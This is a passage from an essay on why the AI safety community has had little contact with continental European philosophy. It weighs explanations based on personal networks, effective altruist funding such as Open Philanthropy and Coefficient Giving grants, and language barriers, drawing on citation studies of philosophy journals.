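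This closeness has advantages. Research moves quickly, most of it is free to read, and discussion on the forums is often more detailed than a referee's report. The disadvantage is that fewer outsiders check the work. Specialists in language processing complain that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, ignore the mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Philosophers similarly complained that LessWrong had badly reinvented parts of analytic philosophy.

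Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2025 about research on whether AI systems scheme against their users. They compared it with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists hoped chimpanzees could learn sign language and read too much into what the animals did. A small, overlapping group of researchers wrote most of the papers on scheming, and most of these researchers already expected superhuman AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues took the risk seriously, so they wanted people who didn't share that expectation to examine the evidence.

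Philosophers could have been among those people. Philosophers of mind and language have studied for decades whether a machine that gives a false answer intends to deceive, and phenomenologists have written at length about intention. If AI safety researchers had wanted this kind of criticism, they could have found it in almost any philosophy department.

### The other groups that networks should shut out

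The network explanation is easier to test because it predicts that the field will be cut off from nearly everyone its members don't know, including mainstream machine-learning researchers and analytic philosophers, not just from one philosophical tradition.

Machine learning partly supports the prediction. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reports that the field still had no independent conference and that its members met at workshops attached to larger events. But Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The gap narrowed a good deal within a few years, once AI systems became powerful enough for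 many computer scientists to take the risk seriously. This suggests that when two groups are separated only because their members don't know each other, they can come into contact once outsiders have a strong enough reason to seek it.

People from other professions meet the barrier too. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, someone with more than twenty years in public health described trying to move into AI safety. Several people had said that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. The commenter objected that public health workers are used to making decisions under great uncertainty. This is a single complaint, but it clearly has nothing to do with the analytic–continental split.

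The analytic philosophers at the Dutch technical universities fit the network explanation better than the divide explanation. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple account on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They find it appealing, but in tension with how people in the field talk. On this account, the Delft philosophers who wrote about meaningful human control have been doing AI safety for years. If safety researchers don't count them, this may be because "AI safety" refers partly to a set of people.

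Dupuy's decades at Stanford suggest that living nearby does not bring someone into the network. One of Overthink's two hosts, a philosopher, lives in San Francisco. He told Ahmed that he saw AI money and borrowed philosophical ideas all around him, but he spoke of the safety community as an outsider and had invited a scholar of that community to explain it.

Explaining a philosopher's contact with AI safety, or lack of it, by whom he knew risks circularity, because knowing people in the field is already close to what "contact" means. To avoid this, defenders of the explanation need to point to ties that existed before the philosopher took any interest in AI, such as a shared office, an old classmate or a mailing list on another subject. The Extropians' email list, which brought Bostrom and Yudkowsky together in the 1990s, comes close, although its members already cared about the future of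 technology. Müller's survey with Bostrom doesn't qualify, because AI was its subject.

### Oxford and the newer European groups

Oxford is the hardest of the three places to explain by networks alone. It has no large AI industry, and its philosophy faculty is one of the strongest analytic departments in the world. Someone who favours the analytic–continental explanation would say AI safety took root there because its arguments made sense to the local philosophers. Someone who favours the network explanation would point to Bostrom's institute and the effective altruists who started out nearby. For years, the institute's AI risk researchers shared an office building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation, where people were looking for good causes.

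Both accounts have some force. Princeton and Pittsburgh also had distinguished analytic departments and produced nothing like Bostrom's institute, so the analytic tradition was not enough by itself. But it is harder to imagine the institute at a university whose philosophers considered expected-value arguments a mistake, because its early visitors would have had fewer people to talk to and its graduates would have had fewer places to go.

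London joined the network through DeepMind, which was founded there in 2010 to build general intelligence and employed early alignment researchers. Émile Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the wider movement for ten years and now attacks it, told Hendrix that two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, already had a long history in the movement. Torres also said that Yudkowsky helped get the company founded and funded. Torres is hostile to the movement, but others can check these claims about who knew whom.

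The newer groups on the European mainland offer a better test, because there the network arrived in cities that already had their own philosophers. In Paris, students from the écoles normales supérieures, which train many French academics, helped to start an association called EffiSciences in the early 2020s. It ran ML4Good, a series of ten-day residential courses on machine learning and the arguments about AI risk. This work led to the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French centre for AI safety, in 2024. Within a few years, its founders reproduced the route from reading group to training camp to job in a country where the field had hardly existed.

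The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Gloor wrote his reply to Metzinger, had its office in Berlin until it moved to London around 2020, as one would expect if closeness to the main hubs matters. Berlin later gained the KIRA Center, a small think tank on AI risk. Its founder, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. His role shows that someone in Berlin can be central to the field's policy work, though the project was international and had its headquarters elsewhere.

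Zurich already had an AI industry when the AI safety network reached it. Google has had a large research office there for years, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened their own. Florian Tramèr's lab at ETH Zurich, the technical university, studies how attackers can make AI systems misbehave, and students have started an alignment group. Engineers there can start working on AI safety without leaving Switzerland.

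A handful of determined students could build a branch of the field in Paris, which weakens any explanation that relies on distance from California. Their groups have recruited mainly people with technical training, as the groups in the Bay Area did. The École normale supérieure in the rue d'Ulm, where Althusser and Derrida taught, is one of the places where such students and continental philosophers share a canteen. If networks are the main cause, some of those philosophers should start attending the Paris groups' seminars within a few years. If only analytic philosophers attend, a lack of acquaintance was not what kept the others away. Lists of speakers and participants would show which has happened, but nobody seems to have compiled them.

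### Whether a shared style came first

People tend to befriend others who think like them, which sociologists call homophily. Someone who enjoys estimating the probability that the world will end will look for others who do, and the resulting network will be full of people who already thought alike. If homophily accounts for the networks in AI safety, then philosophical tradition explains who knows whom, and a follower of Derrida would have no friends in the field because its discussions never appealed to her.

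LessWrong's 2023 survey of its members fits this reply. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that 63.9% of the 558 respondents accepted consequentialist ethics, about twice the share among the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey. Over half worked in computing. The forum's moderators and voters enforce norms of charitable reading and reasoning with probabilities, so a newcomer who rejects reasoning with probabilities would probably not stay long. But the respondents were volunteers and a small part of the readership, and a single survey can't show whether they arrived as consequentialists or became so on the forum.

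The common outlook may also be less uniform than it looks from outside. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. People who disagree about this can still argue in the same way, so this is stronger evidence against shared doctrine than against shared style.

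A shared style doesn't have to come from analytic philosophy, either. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe to transhumanism and to cybernetics, the postwar study of control and communication in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. If AI safety's members learned their way of thinking from engineers and futurists, homophily would explain why they sought one another out, but the analytic–continental split would be only loosely connected with their grouping together.

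In 2023 the Center for AI Safety brought Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and other philosophers to San Francisco for several months to work on AI risk, which helps to separate the effect of social networks from that of philosophical training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have kept publishing on the subject. Apparently, a place to work and colleagues in the field can turn a philosopher with other specialities into a regular contributor, as the network explanation predicts. However, the organisers chose mostly people with analytic training, who may have applied because the arguments already made sense to them.

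A fellowship that admitted phenomenologists and critical theorists on the same terms as analytic philosophers would be more informative. If the continental fellows were as likely as the analytic ones to still be working on AI risk three years later, whether as allies or as critics whom safety researchers answered, not knowing safety researchers personally would be the better explanation for the current lack of contact. If the continental fellows returned to their old subjects while the analytic fellows stayed, their tradition would have made a difference even after they had met safety researchers.

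## Effective altruist funding

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,433,000 for a workshop, some competition prizes and the fellowship that brought Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and other philosophers to the Center for several months in 2023. According to the funding explanation, which generalises from cases like this, a small group of donors, most of them close to effective altruism, paid for the growth of AI safety and chose whom to pay. If they paid philosophers at Oxford and Rutgers to think about the subject and nobody paid philosophers in Freiburg or Bologna to do so, only the first group would have contact with the field, whatever either group had read.

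### The main donor and its totals

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and the couple still provide most of the money. The organisation was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants.

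Two published totals for Coefficient Giving's AI spending look hard to reconcile. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025; this is Angela Müller, not the Erlangen philosopher), a position paper for the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, gives $336 million. Transformer gives more than $205 million since January 2024. Coefficient Giving has since published its own annual figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

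| Amount | Given by | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $336 million | Loi and colleagues | Apparently to the end of 2023 | AI safety grants in the public database |
| Over $205 million | Transformer | January 2024 to late 2025 | Grants for "navigating transformative AI" |
| $168 million | Coefficient Giving | 2024 | Commitments for technical safety, security and field-building |
| $351 million | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | The same |
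| About $400 million | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | 2025 | Public grants from two of the donor's funds |
| Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | The same as for 2024 and 2025 |

The first two figures cover different periods, so they don't conflict. But the donor's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, two and a half times Transformer's figure. Transformer probably counted one category of the grants that were public at the time, while the donor counted everything it had committed, including field-building grants that it files under other categories. The *Bulletin*'s figure for 2025 is higher than the donor's, perhaps because it includes policy work, which the donor's description leaves out.

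If the $336 million figure stops at 2023, the donor had committed about $855 million by the end of 2025 and will commit more in 2026 than in all earlier years combined. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Most of the money is therefore much newer than the isolation it is supposed to explain.

Other donors give less, though their share is growing. The *Bulletin* roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of all donations to AI safety in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. For 2026, the *Bulletin* also expects $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The FTX Future Fund, whose grantees Ahmed and colleagues studied, gave roughly $32 million between February and August 2022, a few months before Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt.

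Some of the donors are European. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million. The funding explanation therefore has to rest on whom the donors chose to fund, not on their nationality.

### Disciplines and countries

The largest grants go to technical research. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory in Berkeley. It also gave the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to start an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant twelve days after the first conversation. The Tsimerman grant is the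 best evidence that donors can deliberately bring a whole discipline into the field.

Philosophy has also received effective altruist funding, mostly at Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom ran, received at least $17 million from Open Philanthropy in its three largest grants. The Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good, received six grants totaling $17.6 million between 2018 and 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute*. Together the institutes received about $35 million over seven years, which is half of what Redwood will receive in two years. Not all of this went to philosophers, since both institutes employed people from other disciplines.

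The donor filed three of its six grants to the Global Priorities Institute under "Other Areas" and the other three under global catastrophic risks. Totals for AI safety therefore probably leave out much of what it has paid philosophers.

Philosophers elsewhere, at three North American universities, received smaller sums for single projects. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois $80,000 for Ben Levinstein's research on alignment and Rutgers $26,675 for Kirk-Giannini to write a paper on how fast AI might advance. The Université de Montréal received $210,552 to study whether AI systems could be conscious and whether they would then matter morally, according to Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*.

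On the European mainland, the money went to other kinds of work. Good Ventures lists $590,000 for the University of Tübingen, where Wieland Brendel studies how to make machine learning more robust. Open Philanthropy gave about $829,000 to the University of Jena for a benchmark to test language models. A Berlin think tank received $444,000 for reports on AI policy (Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis*). Small grants also went to community-building, such as $22,450 to AI Safety Hungary and $25,000 for a retreat in the Netherlands (Open Philanthropy's *EA Netherlands AI Safety Retreat*).

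These five grants add up to about $1.9 million, and none went to a philosophy department. That is suggestive, but finding out whether any philosophy department on the mainland has received a grant would require searching all of the more than 2,600 entries in Open Philanthropy's database by recipient and discipline. Open Philanthropy is willing to fund organisations there. It gave the Dutch fishermen's federation €170,000 to develop a more humane way of catching wild fish.

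### Two institutes and a fellowship

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the Future of Humanity Institute £1,620,452, then worth $1,995,425. The institute put £1 million of this into its reserves, previously about £327,000, and planned to spend the rest on junior staff. It spent about £1 million a year and relied mainly on academic grants, which arrive irregularly. With a year's spending in reserve, it could offer jobs before hearing whether a grant application had succeeded.

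Nick Beckstead investigated the grant for the donor. He considered Bostrom unusually original and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. He also valued the institute's work with DeepMind and the breadth, "values aligned with effective altruism, and philosophical sophistication" of the institute's researchers. His reservations were that junior researchers got little supervision, the institute knew little about machine learning, and much of its best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding.

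Beckstead had a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers, with a thesis on the importance of the far future, and had been a research fellow at the institute. He knew the people before he funded them, which is evidence for the network explanation. His training also gives some support to the divide explanation, since he was an analytic philosopher judging the philosophical quality of others with the same training. But he gave shared values as a reason, and an analytic philosopher who thought that distant generations matter little would have met that test no better than a Heideggerian.

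Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes much larger awards in 2018, of up to £13.4 million over three years, partly conditional on hiring. The Future of Humanity Institute announced this as the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The money went to a training programme for young researchers, full funding for up to eight graduate students, and work on AI governance and biosecurity.

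Two years later, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. It then let the remaining contracts lapse, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024 (404 Media, *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, 2024). The faculty never published its reasons (Daily Nous, *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, 2024), so the closure can't show that the faculty's philosophers rejected the institute's ideas. But money and a shared tradition were not enough to keep the institute in one of the world's leading analytic departments.

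The Global Priorities Institute depended on donors from the start. It opened in 2018 and received its first grant that year from Open Philanthropy, which explained the grant as part of its interest in supporting effective altruism. The institute planned to use the money to hire three early-career fellows in philosophy or economics and two operations staff, and to rent a larger office. According to its *History of GPI*, it also wanted other academics to take up its questions, many of which universities had neglected. The funding created a place for philosophers that would probably not have existed otherwise. The institute closed in 2025.

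The fellowship at the Center for AI Safety cost the least and is the easiest to assess. According to the Center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, fellows had produced eighteen papers by the time of the report. Even if the fellowship used the whole grant, that would be about $80,000 a paper. Fellows also organised workshops, and one edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading analytic journal, so the money brought the subject to readers outside the San Francisco area.

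The Center invited philosophers "from a variety of backgrounds" but described the work as rigorous conceptual analysis. Luke Muehlhauser had called that method hopeless in 2011, and by 2023 he worked for the donor funding it. Nine of the thirteen guest speakers were philosophers or ethicists, mostly well-known analytic ones, and Vincent Müller was the only speaker from a university in mainland Europe. A phenomenologist could reasonably have concluded from the invitation that the Center was looking for other kinds of philosophers.

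The fellowship did reach one analytic philosopher working in mainland Europe. William D'Alessandro came from the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, and while a fellow he wrote about whether an AI that followed strict moral rules would be safe. Center for AI Safety's *Bill D'Alessandro* lists his next post as a fellowship at Oxford, funded by the EU's Marie Curie scheme and Britain's public research funder. Distance didn't keep him out once his travel was funded, and he continued working on the same subject when his funding changed from donations to public money.

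Some of the fellows challenged the field's arguments. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the claim that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself and gather resources, one of the two claims on which the field's basic argument depends. He found a bias towards keeping one's goals and towards keeping options open, but thought that this supported Bostrom's conclusion only weakly. Safety researchers often cite theorems to show that advanced agents must maximise expected utility, but Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. The donor had funded criticism of the field's foundations, though only in a form that safety researchers could readily follow.

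### Whether the money came first

AI safety's isolation was visible before the field received large grants. In 2009 Bostrom counted only three serious books on existential risk, and in 2011 members of LessWrong were arguing about whether academic philosophy had anything to teach them. Philanthropists such as the investor Peter Thiel, who backed the Singularity Institute, already supported the field, but the sums were small. Elon Musk gave Bostrom's institute £1 million in 2015 through a sister organisation, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Worldwide spending on AI safety was still only about $9 million in 2017, and effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019.

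So the large donors can't have started the isolation. At Oxford, too, they arrived after the network had formed. When Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, gave Bostrom's institute general support in 2017, the institute was twelve years old. It already had money from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, and its work on existential risk had European taxpayers' money through the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of projects proposed by individual researchers.

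Donors could still have preserved the isolation by funding more people like those already in the field. A field that grows from a few dozen people to thousands can become more varied, but its funders decide how much it does. According to the *Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, which favours people its staff have heard of. The networks determine whom the staff meet, and the grants pay those people to work in the field.

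The donor's own account supports part of this. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited by staff time and turns down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. It now requires only one person besides the main investigator to sign off on a typical grant. It cites urgency, as its head of AI grantmaking thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. That would leave grantmakers little time to find out which philosophers in places like Leuven are good.

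Lack of money can't be the reason, however, because a second philosophy fellowship of the same size in Vienna or Paris would cost about 0.14% of what the donor expects to commit in 2026. If nobody has set one up, it is most likely because nobody at the donor thought of it or nobody proposed it.

The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from strangers, so its applications could help to distinguish neglect by donors from lack of interest among philosophers. The fund, which is now closing, specialised in small grants, typically about $25,000, and has made more than 820 of them since 2017, worth just under $35 million (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). If philosophers in mainland Europe applied and the fund rejected them more often than other applicants, the donors' choices kept them out. If they hardly ever applied, the cause was what they knew about or wanted to work on.

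A newer call can be used for the same test on a subject where phenomenologists have an obvious claim to expertise. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited applications for research projects and fellowships on whether AI systems could be conscious and what moral and legal status they might have. The deadline was 24 July 2026.

### What European governments paid for

Philosophers of technology in mainland Europe had other sources of money. In the late 2000s the Dutch research council started a programme on responsible innovation, in which philosophers and social scientists worked with engineers on particular technologies and met regularly with potential users of the results. In 2019 the Dutch government awarded about €18 million over ten years to a consortium on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies, led by Twente and including Delft and Eindhoven. That is somewhat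 more than the donation that set a record at Oxford, but it is spread over more years and more universities.

The Dutch consortium studies how technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and climate engineering unsettle the concepts people use to judge them, such as responsibility and nature. The EU's research programmes funded more practical work. One project, SIENNA, also led from Twente, ran from 2017 to 2021 and produced ethical guidance on genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. A philosopher on either project could have written about human extinction, but officials wanted advice about technologies they expected to regulate.

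This helps to explain why some Dutch philosophers write about the ethics of AI but leave out extinction. They followed the empirical turn, and their governments paid for studies of particular technologies. It is hard to say whether the turn or the funding came first, because some of these philosophers, including Jeroen van den Hoven, helped to design the responsible innovation programme. Public money went to both analytic philosophers and postphenomenologists, so it does not support the view that tradition decided who took up extinction.

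The ERC is different because applicants propose their own topics and panels of academics choose among them. Oddbean's *Philosophers Among ERC Starting Grant Recipients*, a repost of a philosophy news item, describes grants of about €1.5 million each over five years, including one to Michael Klenk at Delft. The ERC also supported Bostrom's institute. Since it has funded some work on catastrophe, the shortage of such projects elsewhere in Europe is probably due more to what philosophers chose to propose than to the ERC's rules. The panels' tastes could matter too. Rejected applications would show how much, but they are not public.

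Secure public funding may also have reduced the appeal of donors. A philosopher with five years of money for her own project has much less reason to go to Berkeley for funding than a young philosopher in Britain or America on a one-year contract. National councils also fund philosophers, and Daily Nous reports that several projects led by philosophers won large grants from the Swedish Research Council. Large grants aren't limited to Europe, though. The same site reports that the University of Notre Dame in Indiana received $50.8 million for a project on AI ethics, more than both Oxford institutes got from Open Philanthropy.

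### The critics' reading

Loi and colleagues think the donors' influence goes well beyond paying for research. They argue that effective altruism and longtermism attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley. A company loses nothing by worrying about superintelligence, since its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI escapes it. Work on present harms would cost the company money. Donors then reinforce this preference, partly by placing people in government. Open Philanthropy's technology fellowship put a fellow in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

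The Heinrich example shows that the fellow had access, but not that the fellow changed anybody's mind or had anything to do with Heinrich's selection. The paper also describes the $336 million as money for research focused on alignment, though the money covers AI safety more broadly. The argument about companies is stronger, but it better explains why they tolerate talk of extinction than why Moskovitz and Tuna came to care about it. Coefficient Giving is also spending more on global health and farm animal welfare this year, which a donor interested only in what suits Silicon Valley would have no reason to do.

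People inside the field agree that grantmakers influence what it studies. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and has received Open Philanthropy funding, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided. Transformer reports that he attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If donors can move researchers from one technical method to another, they could presumably have moved some towards European philosophy.

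Loi and colleagues' main philosophical objection is that when even a 1% chance of preventing extinction is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, no present concern can compete, including human rights. This describes "Astronomical Waste" fairly, but it fits the donor's recent statements less well, because they rest on the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, which would matter to people already alive. The objection also doesn't come from the continental tradition. Loi and colleagues appeal to Kant on the worth of persons and to Robert Nozick's idea that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, and the philosophers whom Open Philanthropy paid would have studied both.

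## Language barriers

AI safety researchers write almost entirely in English, and probably few of them read philosophy in any other language. According to the language explanation, this is the main reason they have so little contact with philosophers in Europe. If that is right, researchers in Berkeley would not read a book on AI risk in French, German or Italian, whatever tradition its author belonged to, and a philosopher who reads English slowly would give up on the field's writing. Good figures exist on how language divides philosophers, but they cover philosophy in general, not AI safety.

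### What philosophers cite

In *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017; published in a journal in 2018) ran six counts to find out how far philosophers who write in English ignore work in other languages. They began with the twelve journals that had come top in a poll on a well-known philosophy blog, including *Mind* and *The Philosophical Review*. They took the latest issue of almost all of them as of September 2016, which gave them 93 research articles with 3,556 references. A specialist recorded by hand the language in which each work first appeared, so an English translation of Kant counted as German.

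Only 90 of the 3,556 references (3%) were to works first written in a language other than English, and 68 of the 93 articles had no such references. Most of the cited works from before 1850 were in other languages, as were a third of those from 1850 to 1945. But other languages accounted for only 8 of the 1,236 references to works from 1946 to 1999, and one of the 2,166 references to works published since 2000.

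The editors of these journals also work mostly in English-speaking countries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that 538 of 562 editorial board members (96%) at fifteen leading journals worked at institutions in English-speaking countries, including 377 in the United States. Germany had six and France two. More than half of the 24 editors outside English-speaking countries sat on the board of one journal, *Synthese*.

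They also studied the 100 authors born since 1900 whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard online reference work, cites in the most entries. Of these, 87 were born in English-speaking countries, and most of the others moved to one as students or young scholars. Only Jürgen Habermas spent most of his career elsewhere and wrote mainly in another language. *The 376 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (Schwitzgebel, 2024), a later ranking with a slightly different method, placed Habermas joint 103rd, Sartre joint 156th and Foucault joint 187th. By a preliminary count, Derrida appeared in 27 entries, three too few to make the list.

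Philosophers who write in other languages cite more widely. The table gives the share of references by the original language of the cited work.

| Journals | Articles | Same language as the article | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading English-language | 93 | 97% | (same) | 3% |
| French, German and four other European languages | 96 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Leading Chinese-language | 208 | 51% | 31% | 17% |
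| Leading Spanish-language | 312 | 20% | 44% | 36% |

Influence therefore runs mostly from English to other languages. In the European sample, 29% of references to works published since 2000 were to English originals, compared with the single reference in the other direction. In the Spanish journals, the English share rose from 36% in 1996 to 45% in 2016. The European sample is less reliable because it contains only the suitable journals that a digital archive happened to hold. Its overall figure also hides differences between countries. In the 23 German articles, 71% of references were to German works, so at most 29% were to English works.

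If AI safety follows the same pattern, European philosophers should know Bostrom's work better than safety researchers know theirs. The Karlsruhe researchers fit this expectation, since they read 81 English-language papers on AI and extinction.

### Language or tradition

These figures can't show whether language or tradition is the barrier. Schwitzgebel and colleagues recorded the original language of each work, and the leading English-language journals are overwhelmingly analytic. An article may omit a French philosopher because he wrote in French or because he was a post-structuralist, and the count would be the same. The study also doesn't establish whether the neglect is justified, for example because the best recent work is in English.

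An earlier count by Schwitzgebel provides some evidence. *The Philosophical Review*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Mind* each published only about one article a year that mentioned Nietzsche, Heidegger, Sartre, Foucault or Derrida. All five have been available in English for decades, so language can't be the main reason they were mentioned so rarely. The 2024 ranking also supports this. Johan van Benthem, a Dutch logician who writes in English, appears in 57 entries, more than Sartre (48) or Foucault (44). François Recanati in Paris and Hannes Leitgeb in Munich, who also publish analytic work in English, are on the list too. Habermas appears in more entries than any of them (62), but he spent years in discussion with analytic philosophers.

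Contesi (2023) suggests in *Stylistic appearances and linguistic diversity* that the analytic–continental split is "perhaps primary" among the causes of English-speaking dominance in philosophy. In his view, the adoption of English as a common language can explain why there are fewer recent works in other languages to cite, but not why philosophers who learned English later and publish in it have so little influence. They wrote only about 5% of the 500 works that four leading journals cited most between 1993 and 2013.

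Contesi also quotes Hans-Johann Glock, who wrote in 2008 that "even work that has been translated tends to be ignored", and that strongly analytic departments know second-rate continental philosophers better than accomplished analytic ones such as Jacques Bouveresse in France or Wolfgang Künne in Germany. If he is right, sharing a tradition did not bring these philosophers readers, which counts against the divide explanation. His account is one well-placed observer's impression, and nobody seems to have tested it.

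Contesi's own explanation is style. Referees are unpaid and short of time, so they judge a paper partly by whether it sounds like analytic philosophy, which is harder to imitate in a second language. Figures he takes from Yen and Hung (2019) give this some support. Native English speakers made up 69% of the authors in eighteen analytic journals between 2013 and 2017, but only 42% in the four logic journals among them, where papers rely more on symbols. But two of those four are based in the Netherlands, and they had the fewest native speakers, so location may matter too.

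In *Introduction*, which opens the journal issue containing the citation study, Contesi and Terrone (2018) report that roughly 3 to 4% of the philosophers at leading departments such as New York University and Rutgers appeared to be non-native English speakers, compared with 30 to 40% of the biochemists at the same universities. Biochemists also have to publish in English, so that requirement alone doesn't keep non-native speakers out. Contesi and Terrone add that low numbers aren't necessarily a sign of unfairness, because universities still recruit largely from their own national school systems.

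With regard to language, AI safety is probably closer to biochemistry than to philosophy, since it recruits mainly from technical subjects. Bostrom and Häggström are Swedish, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is German. Their first languages didn't keep them out of the field, though all three write in English.

### Heidegger, Jonas and Foucault in English

If language were the main barrier, we would expect AI safety researchers to use the continental philosophers available in English. Heidegger's *Being and Time* came out in English in 1962, and his essay on technology and Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* followed in 1977. Hans Jonas is an even clearer case, because he taught in New York from the 1950s, wrote some of his books in English, and helped translate *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1984.

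*The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), one of the books Jonas wrote in English, criticises cybernetics. He argued that a torpedo that steers towards its target serves its builders' purpose but has none of its own. This is an objection to describing machines as agents with goals, as AI safety's basic argument does. One reasonable reply is that a machine can be dangerous if it behaves as though it had goals. But few people in the field seem to have discussed Jonas's objection, although it was available in English decades before LessWrong existed.

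Heidegger did reach AI researchers through Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT and then Berkeley. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus used Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to argue that human skill doesn't consist in following rules. Some AI researchers attacked him fiercely, while Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to agree with much of his argument. *Being and Time* had been available in English for ten years by then, so the difference was that someone who knew the programmers argued with them about it. Contesi and Terrone describe a similar idea from the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who thinks philosophy needs "translator-advocates" to bring valuable work from other languages to English readers. AI safety has had few advocates of this kind for Jonas or Foucault.

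### Philosophers who already write in English

Dutch philosophers of technology publish in English, yet most of them have had little contact with AI safety on the question of extinction, so language can't be the reason in their case. If language were the barrier, Scandinavians should also have more contact with the field than Italians or the French, because more of them work in English. Bostrom, Häggström and Aksel Sterri are consistent with this, but three people are too few to establish a pattern.

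Two books by Häggström allow a neater comparison. He published *Here Be Dragons*, about the risks of emerging technologies, in English in 2016, and *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), about AI, in Swedish in 2021. Because the books share an author and much of their subject, a large difference in how often safety researchers cite them would be due mostly to language, though not entirely, since he wrote the Swedish book for general readers.

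### Books that stayed in French or German

Some European writing on AI risk seems never to have been published in English. In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, attacked the idea that machines will soon outgrow human control. Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued nearly the opposite in *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), a book about making AI robustly beneficial. A safety researcher who doesn't read French would miss both books.

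But Hoang and El Mhamdi also write technical papers in English, and Dupuy presented his ideas in English without waiting for a translator. Karl von Wendt, the German novelist, has posted about uncontrollable AI on LessWrong. Authors who want to reach the field can write in English, and they often use their own language for local readers. The language barrier probably keeps more books than arguments from reaching the field.

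These examples may give too favourable a picture, because they come from people English speakers can easily find. If a philosopher in Turin has written a good book on AI and extinction in Italian and nothing in English, she won't appear in a list like this one. Finding out how many such books exist would require searching French, German and Italian library catalogues.

Books translated into English after a delay allow a better test. *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), by the Munich philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld, argues against treating computers as thinking beings, and a free English edition came out in 2022. If safety researchers began to discuss the book after 2022, language had kept it from them, but if they still ignore it, there is another cause.

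### *Superintelligence* in translation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was quickly translated from English into German, French and Italian. Suhrkamp, which also publishes Adorno and Habermas, released the German edition in 2014, the same year as the original. A French edition followed in 2017 from Dunod, known mainly for science books and textbooks, and an Italian one in 2018 from Bollati Boringhieri.

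German critical theorists could therefore buy a translation of the field's best-known book from their own publisher within months of the original. Citation figures suggest that many could have read the original anyway, so any lack of interest had some other cause. The French translation appeared three years after the German one, so comparing German and French reviews and articles from 2014 to 2017 would show whether translation made a difference.

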